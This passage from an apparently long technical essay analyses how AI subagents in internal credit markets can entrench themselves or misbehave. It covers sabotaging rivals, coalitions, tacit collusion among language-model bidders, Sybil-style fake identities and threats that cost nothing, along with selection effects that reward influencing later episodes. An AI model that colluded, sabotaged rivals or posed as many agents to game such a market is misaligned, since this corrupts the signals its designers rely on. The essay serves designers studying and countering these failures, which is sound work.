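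In an internal market, a subagent gains most from spoiling a rival's record when selection depends on rank. *Economy of Minds* selects this way, breeding from the richest subagents and rewriting the poorest. Under such a ranking, a subagent that loses 1 but makes its closest rival lose 3 gains 2 on that rival. The Hayek machine instead removed subagents whose wealth fell below a fixed sum. This weakens the motive to spoil a rival's record but doesn't remove it, since a bankrupt rival also stops bidding.

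Sabotage can even be profitable. Suppose a subagent leaves a state that looks worth 0.90 but is worth only 0.60. A buyer that pays 0.90 loses 0.30 to the saboteur. Buyers that learn from their mistakes will soon bid less, but a poor buyer may go bankrupt first.

Subagents may also influence which tasks the system practices on. Some learning systems choose new training examples that are predicted to improve them most, and subagents in such a system could compete to steer that choice toward examples that suit them.

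The designer can counter all of these methods by scoring subagents on tasks drawn at random from outside the market, in states that no current subagent prepared. Some of the tasks should start partway through, from states saved in old episodes. Otherwise the scores would favor subagents that are good at the early steps of a task.

### Starving rivals of experience

Google's smaller rivals lacked the data to improve because they lacked users. A subagent that learns only from the auctions it wins has the same problem, even if the incumbent does nothing to cause it.

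A newcomer may estimate a state's worth by averaging the outcomes of its own wins. If single outcomes typically vary by 2 credits, the average of n outcomes is typically off by about 2/√n. The typical error is 1 credit after 4 wins and 0.1 after 400. A newcomer that overestimates the state's worth wins the bidding, loses money and learns from it, but one that underestimates it never wins, so it never gets the data that would correct its estimate. Newcomers therefore tend either to go broke or to stop bidding, even when they are as good as the incumbent.

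*Economy of Minds* addresses part of this by setting each newcomer's bid slightly above the highest competing bid, so the newcomer is certain to win the first auction it is eligible for. One win reveals little when outcomes vary this much. With the figures above, a newcomer needs 4 wins to bring the typical error down to 1 credit, and 64 to bring it down to a quarter of a credit. Detecting small improvements therefore takes many more trials than detecting large ones.

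A newcomer needs fewer trials if it can see the incumbent's records, because they show what each state was worth after the incumbent acted. But the records can't show what would have followed a different action, so the newcomers that could improve the system most, which are those that would act differently, still need trials of their own.

### Selection that rewards influence on later episodes

Breeding new subagents from successful ones can favor behavior that brings long-term reward, even if no subagent planned for it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this in a small game where a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self. At each step the learner cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and the previous one.

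| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current step's reward by 0.5 and lowers the next step's by 1. A learner that always defects earns −0.5 a step, and one that always cooperates earns 0. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so a truly myopic learner should defect.

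The learners almost always defected under ordinary training, but many cooperated when population-based training was added, even though the reward and the discount factor stayed the same. Population-based training trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Cooperation was especially common in large populations with frequent selection. A few learners cooperated by chance and earned more than the others, so the program copied them.

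Cooperation appeared even when selection took place after every step, so selecting over a longer period can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favors cooperators because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated one step earlier too, and is now receiving the reward for that.

One experiment tested this idea without selection, using Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action. If both previous actions were equally common, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But a learner with settled habits mostly sees the reward for defecting twice, which is −0.5, or for cooperating twice, which is 0, so cooperating can look better. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. A discount factor of zero therefore doesn't guarantee myopic behavior, even without selection.

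As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that makes a sacrifice in one copy has moved on by the time the benefit arrives, so another learner collects it. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen in ordinary training, except in a population of ten with selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

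Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news recommender. Population-based training produced accurate recommenders sooner, but they also changed users' interests faster and further, and changed which users stayed. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, so tests on weak learners may miss the problem.

The Hayek machine and *Economy of Minds* both breed from wealthy subagents, so they apply the same kind of selection. A designer could run several copies of the task and move subagents between them. This would help against a subagent that makes sacrifices to change its environment for its own later benefit, for example by leaving files for itself. It would not help against sacrifices that bankrupt a rival, because bankruptcy removes the rival from every copy. It would also help less if the next subagent to arrive is a child of the one that made the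 sacrifice. In the Hayek machine, a child owes its parent a tenth of its profits, so part of the benefit would return to the parent. The method failed in the more realistic of the two settings, so a designer should test it before relying on it.

### Coalitions that bankruptcy can't reach

A subagent that always bids more than winning is worth loses money until the market removes it. Subagents that cooperate can escape this, because one member's loss may be another's gain. An appendix to *Economy of Minds* works out what matters for a group. Its total wealth changes over an episode by

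rewards that members collect + payments from outsiders − payments to outsiders

where the outsiders include the "house", which receives the first payment of each episode. Payments between members cancel out. The appendix proves that the market eventually removes the whole group if every part of it that could survive loses money, on average, in its dealings with outsiders and the environment. If some part at least breaks even, it may persist or even become a monopoly.

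For example, suppose A opens an episode by paying the house 2. B then pays A 9 for a state from which B can earn only 5. A gains 7 and B loses 4, so together they gain 3. The market will remove B unless A returns some of the credits, which it can do by overpaying B in a later episode. If A does, both survive, and A's wealth greatly overstates the value of its work.

The theorem covers only groups that lose money, but a coalition can do harm and still profit. In the side deal described earlier, one capable subagent pays another to stop bidding, and the state sells for about 8 instead of 10. Such a pair will never go bankrupt if they are the best subagents in the market.

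The formula also leaves out the credits that new subagents start with. If the designer gives each new subagent 10 credits and lets it choose its own bids, a coalition can collect those credits. The newcomer bids its 10 credits for a worthless state that its partner left behind, then goes bankrupt, and the partner keeps the money. Baum's rule that parents pay their children's starting credits prevents this. A designer can also prevent it by setting newcomers' bids centrally.

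To find coalitions, the designer can apply the formula to sets of subagents that often trade with one another. A pair deserves attention if one member regularly pays the other more for a state than the state turns out to be worth. The formula won't reveal coalition members that refrain from bidding, since they make no payments.

### Collusion that nobody arranged

Bidders may learn to hold back without agreeing to. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) recounts a 2020 finding by Emilio Calvano and colleagues that independent learning programs in repeated pricing games settled, without communicating, on prices above the competitive level. Later work found that language models given a short instruction to maximize profit reached such prices within a few dozen periods.

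*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) reports research that attributes high prices set by programs to too little exploration. A program may try an aggressive move at an unlucky moment, see it fail and never try it again, so it never learns that the move would usually be profitable. Forcing programs to explore pushed prices toward the competitive level. In an internal market, the equivalent of a high price is a low bid. Two rivals may both bid 6 for a state worth 10, and neither tests whether a bid of 7 would win more often. Occasional random bids would break this pattern, although the system would lose some output while bidders experiment.

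Silent collusion requires each side to predict the other, so using a different AI model for each subagent may make it harder, but does not reliably prevent it. In markets of firms run by language models, *Who Leads and Who Collects* found that the tendency to collude depends on the particular model, and that mixing models did not in itself reduce collusion. Only a market in which every firm used a different model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) cites a larger effect, in which a price increase of about 22% fell to 7–10% when the agents differed. A designer should therefore measure each model's tendency to collude rather than assume that variety will prevent it.

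*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* also argues that bidders built on the same model can reduce a seller's income even if each of them bids competitively. Suppose two bidders each choose a bid uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The higher bid averages 2/3 if the bids are independent, but only 1/2 if the bidders always choose the same number. Each bidder's bids have the same distribution in both cases, so a test that examines bidders one at a time can't detect the difference.

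A lower price isn't always a distortion in an internal market, though, because bids there should estimate what a state is worth. When several equally capable bidders make independent errors, the winning bid is usually an overestimate, and the seller receives too much. If they all make the same error, the price is lower but right on average. A designer should therefore compare resale prices with what states later yield, not with what independent bidders would have paid.

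Unusual prices don't prove collusion either. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) treated prices above the competitive level and repeated one-cent undercutting as evidence that language models were colluding. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), Struski, Swistak and colleagues question that inference. They repeated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith, replacing the people with language models. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers each knew only their own limit price, and a competitive market would produce six trades a round at $2.00.

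None of the three models tested fully reached that outcome in five rounds. GPT-5.4 mini came closest, with an average price of $2.13 in the last round. The larger GPT-5.4 achieved only 36–67% of the possible gains from trade, because its traders kept improving their offers by a cent until the round ended. So prices can be wrong because of bad trading as well as collusion. One way to separate the two explanations is to run the same bidders in a single round with no later meetings. If prices are still wrong, collusion is an unlikely cause.

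Language models can also compete too hard. In *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026), five firms sold the same product for 365 simulated days, and firms that went bankrupt could not return. Customers compared three firms at a time. When Gemini 3 Flash ran the firms, they cut prices below cost and 87% went bankrupt. The surviving monopolist then charged about 3.4 times the unit cost. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran them, none went bankrupt, and prices averaged about 1.9 times cost. These figures come from only three runs per setting.

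The Gemini result resembles a price war whose winner then raises prices to recover its losses, whether or not any firm planned it. An internal market that permanently deletes bankrupt subagents could produce an incumbent in the same way.

### One subagent posing as many

In the second market in *Agent Bazaar*, twelve sellers offer used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. One dishonest agent controls several of the sellers and advertises poor cars as better ones, writing in a different style under each name. Buyers rate their purchases, and a seller's reputation is the share of positive ratings among its last ten. When the reputation of one of its sellers falls below 0.3, the dishonest agent retires that name and opens a new one with a reputation of 0.8. Computer scientists call this use of many false identities a Sybil attack.

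The attack earned the agent a smaller share of revenue than its share of the sellers. When it controlled three of the twelve sellers, it took less than 5% of revenue, and when it controlled nine, it took 10–17%, depending on which model the buyers used. But the attack also hurt honest trade. As the number of false sellers rose from three to nine, buyers grew wary and bids fell from about ten a round to six. The false sellers' reputations dropped to 0.4–0.5 while honest sellers' stayed near 1, but ordinary buyers did not consistently use this signal.

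Karten and colleagues tried two defenses. When false sellers made up half the market, instructing buyers to check each listing against typical prices and the seller's reputation cut the false sellers' revenue share by about 30%. Training a small model for the task raised its detection rate from 88% to 92%, but it still sometimes bought from false sellers.

In an internal market, a subagent could use extra identities for several purposes.

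- **Escaping a bad record.** A subagent close to bankruptcy creates a copy, which starts with full credits and no history of losses.
- **Collecting subsidies.** If each newcomer receives 6 credits' worth of trial wins, ten false newcomers receive 60.
- **Gaining votes.** Splitting its wealth defeats a voting rule with diminishing returns, as in the quadratic example above.
- **Imitating competition.** An incumbent that controls its closest "rival" can have it bid low, so the auction looks contested while the price stays down.

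Unlike a website that can't tell who its sellers are, the designer of an internal market has a system that creates every subagent. That system can record each subagent's parent and base model, apply a subagent's bad record to its copies and limit subsidies to each family. Measuring concentration by family also matters, because concentration can look lower when related subagents are counted separately. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* reports that identifying which bidders belonged together raised measured concentration by 247.5%, and that grouping bidders by their behavior in public bidding records raised it by 324.5%. The second method is useful when subagents have different ancestors but act together.

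A designer shouldn't respond by banning clones, because they are useful as rivals. Each clone should keep its own wealth and learn from its own profits, even if the designer adds their wealth together when checking how much control one family has.

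## Choosing the auction and payment rule

Clones and newcomers limit an incumbent through their bids, and the payment rule determines how much those bids matter. Under the first-price rule, which the bucket brigade uses, the winner pays its own bid to the previous actor. Under the second-price rule, the winner pays the second-highest bid but the previous actor receives the highest. The credit-conserving Vickrey rule sets both amounts at the second-highest bid.

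A designer can compare the rules by asking how much an incumbent pays to keep control when it isn't the best subagent, whether a state's value reaches the subagents that acted earlier, and who covers any shortfall in credits.

### A threat that costs nothing

In the earlier example from Chang and colleagues, a state is worth 1 to the incumbent and 2 to its rival, but the incumbent bids 100 and the rival bids 0. These bids lead to very different payments under the three rules.

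| Rule | Incumbent pays | Previous actor receives | Incumbent's gain | Designer adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 100 | 100 | −99 | 0 |
| Second-price | 0 | 100 | +1 | 100 |
| Credit-conserving Vickrey | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |

Under the first-price rule, the incumbent could lose less by bidding less. But it has to bid at least 2 to keep out a rival that would pay up to 2, and at that bid it loses 1 a round. In general, an incumbent that keeps out a better rival this way loses at least the difference between the rival's worth and its own each round. The system loses the same difference because the worse subagent acts.

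Under the other two rules, the incumbent pays nothing for its bid of 100 as long as the rival bids 0. If the rival bid 2, the incumbent would have to pay 2 and would lose 1 a round, just as under the first-price rule. But the rival loses the auction either way, so it has no reason to bid. If working out a bid takes computation, as it does for a language model, the rival has a small reason not to bid. In a market like Baum's, the incumbent must own 100 credits to bid 100, but it doesn't spend them, so it can make the same threat in every auction.

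An incumbent can still deter rivals under the first-price rule. If the rival has stopped competing, the incumbent can lower its bid, although the rival can then win with a low bid whenever it tries again. The rule also does little to help a rival that isn't yet better than the incumbent. In the earlier first-price example, an incumbent worth 10 kept out an entrant that would have been worth 12 after training, without ever taking a loss.

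Free threats may become more effective when the same bidders meet repeatedly. *Reputation in repeated second-price auctions* (1988) models two bidders in a series of auctions for items that are worth the same to both, though neither knows exactly how much. One has a reputation for bidding aggressively. The other has to bid cautiously, because winning against an aggressive bidder suggests that it has overestimated the item's value. The seller's revenue falls sharply. Under the credit-conserving rule, that revenue goes to the subagent that acted before.

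A reserve price, the minimum the winner must pay, can make the threat costly again. If the reserve in the example is 1.50, the incumbent pays 1.50 for something worth 1 and loses 0.50 a round. If it is 0.50, the incumbent still makes a profit and stays. *All equilibria of the Vickrey auction* (2004) proves that with three or more bidders whose values are independent and private, any effective reserve price leaves only one equilibrium. The example falls outside that theorem because it has two bidders with fixed values. To set a useful reserve, a designer has to know roughly what a state is worth, and a reserve that is too high leaves the state unsold and stops the task.

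### Bubbles, clones and a subagent that sells to itself

Chang and colleagues compared payment rules in small simulated tasks, with and without clones. Each subagent used reinforcement learning to set its bids, with its own profits as the reward.

The simplest task, Market Bandit, had a single state and four actions, with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A random selection of subagents sat out each round so every subagent had a chance to win and learn what its action was worth. The second-price market with clones produced the bids closest to the true values and chose actions best. Without clones, second-price bids were more spread out, because a subagent well ahead of its nearest rival has little reason to learn exactly what its action is worth. This spread matters little in a one-step task, but in a longer task the bid becomes another subagent's income.

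The second task, Chain, had six states in a row and two actions, one moving left and the other right. The only reward was 0.8 for reaching the right-hand end, and each episode stopped after 20 steps. Without clones, bids under the first-price and credit-conserving rules fell almost to zero. First-price winners learned to pay as little as possible. Under the credit-conserving rule, each state sold for the second-best bid, so the price fell with each step back from the reward toward the start. With clones, the value of the final reward reached the early states under both rules, and the credit-conserving bids were more accurate.

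The second-price rule led to price bubbles in Chain even with clones. The subagent that moved left bid more than the one that moved right, although moving left never helped. Clones should have closed the gap between the two highest bids, but these subagents drew each bid at random from a learned range. Suppose two clones draw bids between 0.7 and 0.9. On average, the higher bid is about 0.83 and the lower about 0.77, and this gap adds almost 0.07 credits to the market with every sale. Twelve sales add as much as the final reward, so passing a state back and forth becomes profitable. Baum and Durdanovic saw a similar failure when their subagents found ways to create money.

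None of the markets without clones found the best policy in Chain. The credit-conserving market with clones learned it from the fewest trials.

The third task, Duality, shows how an honest subagent can become entrenched. The task has two main states, A and B. In state A, a "mover" earns 0.5 by taking the system to B, while a "stayer" earns 0.3 by leaving it in A. In state B, the stayer earns 0.5 by returning the system to A, but the mover would send it into a trap with endless losses. Alternating between A and B therefore earns 0.5 a step, compared with 0.3 for staying in A.

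Under the credit-conserving rule without clones, state B has value only to the stayer, so the stayer gets B for nothing and the mover receives nothing for delivering it. State A is therefore worth only 0.5 to the mover. The stayer can earn 0.3 in A and sell A again at a price set by the mover's bid of 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.99, A is worth 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.5 to the stayer, or about 0.80. The stayer therefore outbids the mover every time, pays itself, and keeps the system in A.

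Adding a clone of the stayer helps because the clone also bids for B, which raises the price of B and so pays the mover for going there. In the experiment, the market with clones learned a better policy than the one without them. Enforcing honesty or myopia would not help, since both subagents already bid truthfully and consider one transaction at a time.

In a later test, the winning subagent had to give way to another. The market controlled three ready-made skills: opening a door, walking to a green square and walking to a blue square. The experimenters first put the reward at the green square, then moved it to the blue one. A credit-conserving market with clones adapted much faster than a single learner that chose among the same three skills. This is encouraging, but the earlier winner had no stored wealth to defend its position with.

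Chang and colleagues also didn't test extreme threats. They scaled rewards so that all bids fell between 0 and 1, which ruled out a bid of 100 for a state worth 1. In Market Bandit, subagents were randomly absent, so none could win every time.

### One, two and four bidders

Chang and colleagues could add clones because they controlled every subagent. Gemp and colleagues studied markets without exact clones, because independent owners would not reduce their own profits by supplying clones and would try to stop competitors from copying their models.

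Gemp and colleagues' first test was a simulated translation network. Subagents passed a text from one language to another, and finishing a task paid $1. Going from French to English cost 50 cents directly but only 2 cents through Spanish, so the market had to find the cheaper route. They varied the number of subagents on each link between two languages.

With one subagent per link, a text often had only one interested buyer. Under the first-price rule, that buyer learned to bid almost nothing. Under the credit-conserving rule, it bid truthfully but paid the second-highest bid, which was zero. Under either rule, the seller couldn't cover its costs and went bankrupt. Its exit left the subagent before it with one fewer buyer, so that subagent's price fell too. The losses spread back through the network until the whole market failed.

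The second-price rule kept sellers in business, but only because the designer subsidized them. At the Spanish step, the subsidy was 88 cents in a task that paid a dollar. A designer who controls the supply of credits can afford this in a narrow sense, since issuing them is free. But the credits also count as wealth, and here a subagent would accumulate it by facing no competition.

Success rates rose under all three rules when each link had two or more subagents, with costs ranging from half to one and a half times the usual figure. With only two per link, results in the first-price market depended on how the subagents learned to bid. Gemp and colleagues tried four learning methods.

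- **Mirror descent** lowers a subagent's bid, relative to its estimate of the state's worth, after a win and raises it after a loss. It worked with two bidders.
- **Proximal policy optimization (PPO)**, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, adjusts bids to increase profit. It also worked with two.
- **Thompson sampling** draws a guess of the rival's bid at random from the subagent's current beliefs and bids that amount. Even when those beliefs are centered on the right figure, half the guesses are too low, so a better subagent loses half its auctions to worse ones. This often broke the chain of sales.
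- **The Bayes-optimal method** chooses the bid with the highest expected profit under current beliefs. When a low bid loses, the loss only confirms what the subagent already believed. It becomes certain too early and never finds the right bid.

All four methods succeeded with four subagents per link. A second bidder therefore protects a market only if both bidders learn well. Theory also suggests that the best bidder should have a close rival. *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions* (2021) analyzes bidders that favor the bids with the highest average payoff so far. If exactly two bidders share the highest value, they end up playing an equilibrium in almost every round, but if only one has the highest value, play may never settle.

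Gemp and colleagues required truthful bids under the second-price and credit-conserving rules, so they couldn't observe whether subagents would learn to make free threats. Their results show how each rule affects truthful bidders who face too little competition.

### First-price markets of language models

Gemp and colleagues chose the first-price rule for their larger experiments because it needs no subsidy and passes more value back than the credit-conserving rule. In the News Market, subagents answered research questions about invented corporate controversies using four collections of documents, such as news reports and medical journals. Two subagents competed to search each collection, one with narrow queries and the other with broad ones, and a sales subagent wrote the final answer. In a second test, HotpotQA, the market had to combine facts from ten paragraphs, each of which only one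 subagent could read.

| Setup | News Market, correct | Cost per task | HotpotQA, correct | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model working alone | 48.4% | 0.035¢ | 84.8% | 0.042¢ |
| Large model working alone | 78.8% | 1.060¢ | 91.2% | 1.677¢ |
| Market of small models, PPO bids | 40.0% | 0.053¢ | 58.0% | 0.292¢ |
| Market of small models, mirror descent bids | 73.4% | 0.102¢ | 85.0% | 0.344¢ |

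The News Market closed 82% of the gap between the small and large models at about a tenth of the large model's cost. Its active subagents also made a profit, which they could not have done against perfect clones. In HotpotQA, the best market was no more accurate than the small model alone and cost about eight times as much. Most of that cost came from an assessor, a central model that scored each subagent's likely usefulness from 0 to 10 before the bidding. An incumbent could also influence the auction through the assessor, not only through price, if the text it leaves behind can raise its own score or lower a rival's.

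PPO did badly in both tests because it compares each profit with an average of past profits. As rivals bid more, margins shrink, so even a winning bid can earn less than that average, and PPO learns to bid less. If a rival withdraws for this reason, a designer could easily blame the incumbent instead of the rival's learning method.

The third test used Omni-MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Three generators competed to propose a solution, three verifiers to check it and three refiners to improve it. A single submitter bid against the verifiers and refiners for the right to hand in the current answer, so work continued only when a verifier or refiner outbid the submitter.

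| Method | Accuracy | Refinements per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 69.17% | 0 |
| Always refine once | 70.54% | 1 |
| Always refine twice | 71.80% | 2 |
| A prompted model decides when to refine | 72.59% | 0.24 |
| Auction | 74.83% | 0.28 |

The auction beat every alternative by a statistically significant margin. PPO bids worked well here. The submitter had no competitor in its role, and only the value of further work limited what it could gain. These experiments show that a first-price market can organize useful work, but Gemp and colleagues didn't run the same language models under the other two rules.

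### What first-price bidding loses

In a first-price auction, a subagent makes no profit if it bids its full value, so it bids less, which economists call shading. If all subagents shade equally, the one with the highest value still wins. But suppose a subagent worth 10 bids 8 because it expects weak competition, while one worth 9 bids 8.50. The second wins, and the system loses 1 unit of value. A second-price auction with truthful bids avoids this error.

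*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) examines how much value first-price auctions can lose. The price of anarchy is the value an auction produces in its worst equilibrium, as a share of the value produced by always choosing the best bidder. Earlier work had shown that this share is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, for a first-price auction. If bidders' values are independent, it is at least 1 − 1/e², or about 86.5%.

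Strong competition raises the guarantee. If at least two bidders are always worth a fraction α of the best bidder's average value, the guarantee becomes

(1 − 1/e) + α/e

For α = 0.5, the guarantee is about 82%, but the condition has to hold reliably. If two bidders reach 90% of the best value in at least 90% of auctions, the guarantee stays at 63%. It rises to about 74% with four such bidders and about 84% with 16.

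These are worst cases, and the losses in simulations were much smaller. Trivedi and colleagues used recorded answers from 110 language models to more than 30,000 prompts, and had the models bid for the right to answer each one. The auctions achieved 99.2% of the possible value in a typical equilibrium, and 98.8% in one chosen to lose as much value as possible. Always using the single best model achieved 78.1%.

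They also compared groups of four models with almost the same best possible result but different levels of competition.

| Group | Average gap between best and runner-up | Winner's average shading | Value lost in a bad equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four similar models | 7.7% | 12.3% | 0.4% |
| Four models with different strengths | 17.1% | 19.8% | 1.2% |
| Two strong models, two weak | 15.9% | 22.3% | 0.8% |
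| One strong model, three weak | 35.6% | 29.1% | 5.1% |

Replacing one weak model with a second strong one reduced the loss from 5.1% to 0.8%. This is good evidence that giving an incumbent even one strong rival helps.

The guarantee has two limits that matter for entrenchment. It assumes that nobody bids more than winning is worth to them, but an incumbent might overbid to drive out a rival. It also covers only a single auction in which bidders already play an equilibrium, so it doesn't apply while bidders are still learning or when threats carry over from one auction to the next.

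It also does not protect the seller. In an ordinary auction, low bids transfer money from the seller to the winner without wasting it. In an internal market, the seller's income is the reward for earlier work, so low bids weaken the incentive to do that work. The effect compounds with each sale. With a discount of 1% a sale, the earlier improvement that cost 0.05 and added 0.20 to the final reward stopped being worthwhile at 138 sales. If each buyer instead bids 12.3% below its value, as in the group of similar models, the improvement stops being worthwhile at 11 sales. At 29.1%, it stops at five. A first-price market with weak competition can therefore usually choose the right subagent at each step but still plan only a few steps ahead.

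Trivedi and colleagues suggest that the operator enter its own model, announce that model's value for the prompt and bid exactly that amount. The bid acts as a reserve price that adjusts to each prompt. If the model's value averages 80% of the best bidder's, the guarantee rises to about 93%. In an internal market, the designer could use a frozen copy of an earlier incumbent, which would also set a minimum for the seller's income.

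They also consider removing weak models before the auction. This strengthens competition among the rest but does harm if it removes the best one. It is a risky way to counter entrenchment, because the filter may remove a promising newcomer whose record is still short.

### Why entrants avoid open auctions

In human auctions, the format also affects who takes part. In an ascending auction, the most common open format, the price rises until only one bidder is left. The outcome resembles that of a second-price auction, since the winner pays roughly what the runner-up was willing to pay. Klemperer (2000), in *What Really Matters in Auction Design*, warned that ascending auctions are especially vulnerable to predation and entry deterrence. A strong bidder can always answer a weaker one's bid, so the weaker one may not enter. With sealed bids, the strong bidder has to guess how much to bid and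 may guess too low, which gives the weaker bidder a chance to win.

European governments soon provided a test by selling licenses for third-generation (3G) mobile networks. *How (Not) to Run Auctions* (Klemperer, 2001) compares sales that raised between €20 and €650 per person for similar licenses. Britain, which sold first, had four established operators and originally planned to offer four licenses. An ascending auction might have scared away newcomers, so Britain's advisers designed a hybrid in which the price would rise until five bidders remained, and those five would then submit sealed bids.

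When a fifth license became available, Britain switched to an ordinary ascending auction. No company could win more than one license, so at least one had to go to a newcomer. Nine newcomers bid, and the sale raised €39 billion.

The Netherlands copied the ascending format but had five licenses and five established operators. The strongest potential newcomers formed partnerships with incumbents instead of bidding against them. The one newcomer that bid, Versatel, stopped after an incumbent threatened to sue it for damages if it continued. The sale raised less than €3 billion, compared with a government forecast of almost €10 billion. In Switzerland, the field shrank from nine bidders to four in the week before an ascending auction of four licenses, partly because the government allowed last-minute joint bids.

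In 2001 Denmark had four incumbents and sold four licenses, using sealed bids and keeping the number of bidders secret. A newcomer won a license and one incumbent got none. The sale raised €95 per person, almost twice what most analysts had expected. Hong Kong had planned a similar auction at about the same time, but its incumbents successfully lobbied for an ascending one, and only four companies entered for four licenses.

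Klemperer was the British government's main adviser on auction theory, so he was partly judging his own work. The sales also differed in more than their format. Investors' enthusiasm for 3G collapsed during the period, and companies learned from the British auction which rivals were strongest. A spare license wasn't enough to attract a newcomer in Belgium and Greece, unattractive markets that each had three incumbents and offered four licenses. But Klemperer had predicted the Dutch failure, and market conditions don't easily explain the Danish result, since they were worse by then.

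Timber sales provide evidence from many more auctions. *Comparing Open and Sealed Bid Auctions* (Athey, Levin and Seira Bejarano, 2011) studied sales by the US Forest Service, which used both formats. Sealed bidding attracted more small bidders and shifted sales toward them, and it could also raise more revenue. A model in which companies decide whether an auction is worth entering accounted for the size of these effects.

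Sealed bidding and first-price payment are separate choices. The Danish winners all paid the fourth-highest bid, so secrecy, rather than first-price payment, probably accounts for much of the result there. An internal market that uses sealed bids at every step may still behave like an open auction if it publishes the bids afterward, because an incumbent that sees a newcomer's bid can top it the next time the same kind of state comes up. The designer should therefore hide the bids and the number of bidders from the subagents.

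In a sealed first-price auction, a strong incumbent shades its bid, which sometimes lets a slightly worse rival win. This helps newcomers, but it also means that the best subagent doesn't always win. Trivedi and colleagues' simulations suggest that this does little harm when competition is close. In a market that has to learn, an occasional win by a second-best subagent may also be worthwhile because it gives that subagent experience.

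### Matching the rule to the rivals available

A designer who can give every subagent an equal rival has good reason to use the credit-conserving rule. It passed value back most accurately in Chang and colleagues' tests, and if clones share a bidding network, an incumbent that overbids has to pay the inflated price. Without such rivals, the first-price rule is safer, preferably with at least four capable bidders for each role or a bidder supplied by the designer. The plain second-price rule is a weak choice in either case because it allows free threats and also creates credits.

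| Rule | What a worse incumbent pays to hold control | What earlier subagents receive | Who covers a shortfall | Failure it invites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, sealed | At least its rival's advantage, every round | The winning bid, which is below the state's worth | Nobody needs to | With few rivals, bids sink and earlier subagents go bankrupt |
| Second-price | Nothing, once rivals stop bidding | The highest bid, even if it is inflated | The designer | Free threats, price bubbles and growing subsidies |
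| Credit-conserving Vickrey, no clones | Nothing, once rivals stop bidding | The second-highest bid, which may be zero | Nobody needs to | Free threats, unpaid earlier work and subagents that keep a state by selling it to themselves |
| Credit-conserving Vickrey, clones with a shared bidding network | Roughly its own inflated bid | Close to the state's full worth | Nobody needs to | The best subagents only break even, so wealth no longer shows which they are |
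| Open ascending | Nothing, if rivals stay away | About what the runner-up would pay | Nobody needs to | Weaker newcomers never enter |

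## Choosing how newcomers enter and failures leave

All these payment rules work better when an incumbent has capable rivals, but none of them creates those rivals. A designer also needs rules for making new subagents, giving them a first chance to act, and removing the ones that fail.

### Fixed bids and a guaranteed first win

*Economy of Minds* has a detailed set of such rules for language models. All its subagents run on the same frozen model and differ only in their written instructions. One part of the instructions describes when to enter an auction, and the other what to do after winning. Payments follow the bucket brigade.

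Each subagent's bid is set at its first auction and never changes. It equals the highest competing bid plus a small premium, so the newcomer always wins that auction. In the designers' tests, this rule worked better than letting the language model choose bids, giving every subagent the same bid, or using Holland's method of bidding a share of wealth.

Every subagent pays rent at regular intervals, and the system deletes those that run out of credits. It makes new ones by slightly changing the instructions of a rich subagent or correcting those of a failing one. For example, in a task about cutting the cost of data transfers between cloud regions, one subagent kept requesting expensive evaluations of code that had not improved, so its successor's instructions required cheap checks first.

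Suppose acting in some state is worth 10 to an incumbent (its reward plus the resale price, minus the cost of acting), but its bid is fixed at 8. With a premium of 0.10, an equally good newcomer enters at 8.10, outbids the incumbent in every later auction for that state, and earns 1.90 each time it wins. The incumbent can't respond because its bid is fixed. After about 20 such entries, the winning bid reaches 10, and only a better subagent can enter at a profit.

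Fixed bids thus take away an incumbent's main way of keeping rivals out, even when the rivals are worse. A newcomer worth only 9 would also enter at 8.10 and make a profit, while the system would lose 1 each time the newcomer acted. The losses would continue until later newcomers pushed the bid above 9.

A bad newcomer keeps winning until its money runs out, so its starting wealth determines how long the trial lasts. If the top bid is 10, a newcomer worth 8 enters at 10.10 and loses 2.10 per win. With 5 starting credits, it goes bankrupt on its third win, and by then the system has earned 6 less than it would have with an incumbent worth 10 in control. A newcomer worth 9.90 loses 0.20 per win and lasts for 25 wins, over which the system earns 2.50 less.

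### A guarantee that assumes good newcomers

Theorem 1 of *Economy of Minds* bounds these bids in the long run, for a state that keeps recurring. The highest bid among the surviving subagents is at most what the best possible subagent is worth, and falls short of that by no more than the largest premium.

The proof has two parts. First, subagents that bid more than they are worth eventually go bankrupt. Second, if the highest bid is too low, a nearly ideal newcomer can enter at a profit and has some chance of surviving forever. With an endless supply of such newcomers, one eventually will. A mediocre incumbent would then have to bid more than it is worth to keep the state, so it can't hold it indefinitely.

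The theorem assumes that whenever the highest bid is too low by more than the premium, the system has a positive probability of creating a nearly ideal subagent. This is the assumption most likely to fail in an entrenched market. If the system makes newcomers by slightly altering the incumbent's instructions, it may never produce a subagent that takes a very different approach.

Even a tiny probability satisfies the theorem, so it puts no limit on how long the process takes. If one newcomer in a thousand is nearly ideal and half of those survive, the system needs about 2,000 newcomers on average to get one such survivor. The detailed account of the data-transfer task traces only eight changes to the instructions in a run of 30 episodes.

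The theorem also assumes that payoffs stay steady, but a subagent's resale price changes whenever a newcomer raises the next bid. The survival argument leaves out rent, which could bankrupt a subagent between opportunities to act even if it is the best one in a rare state.

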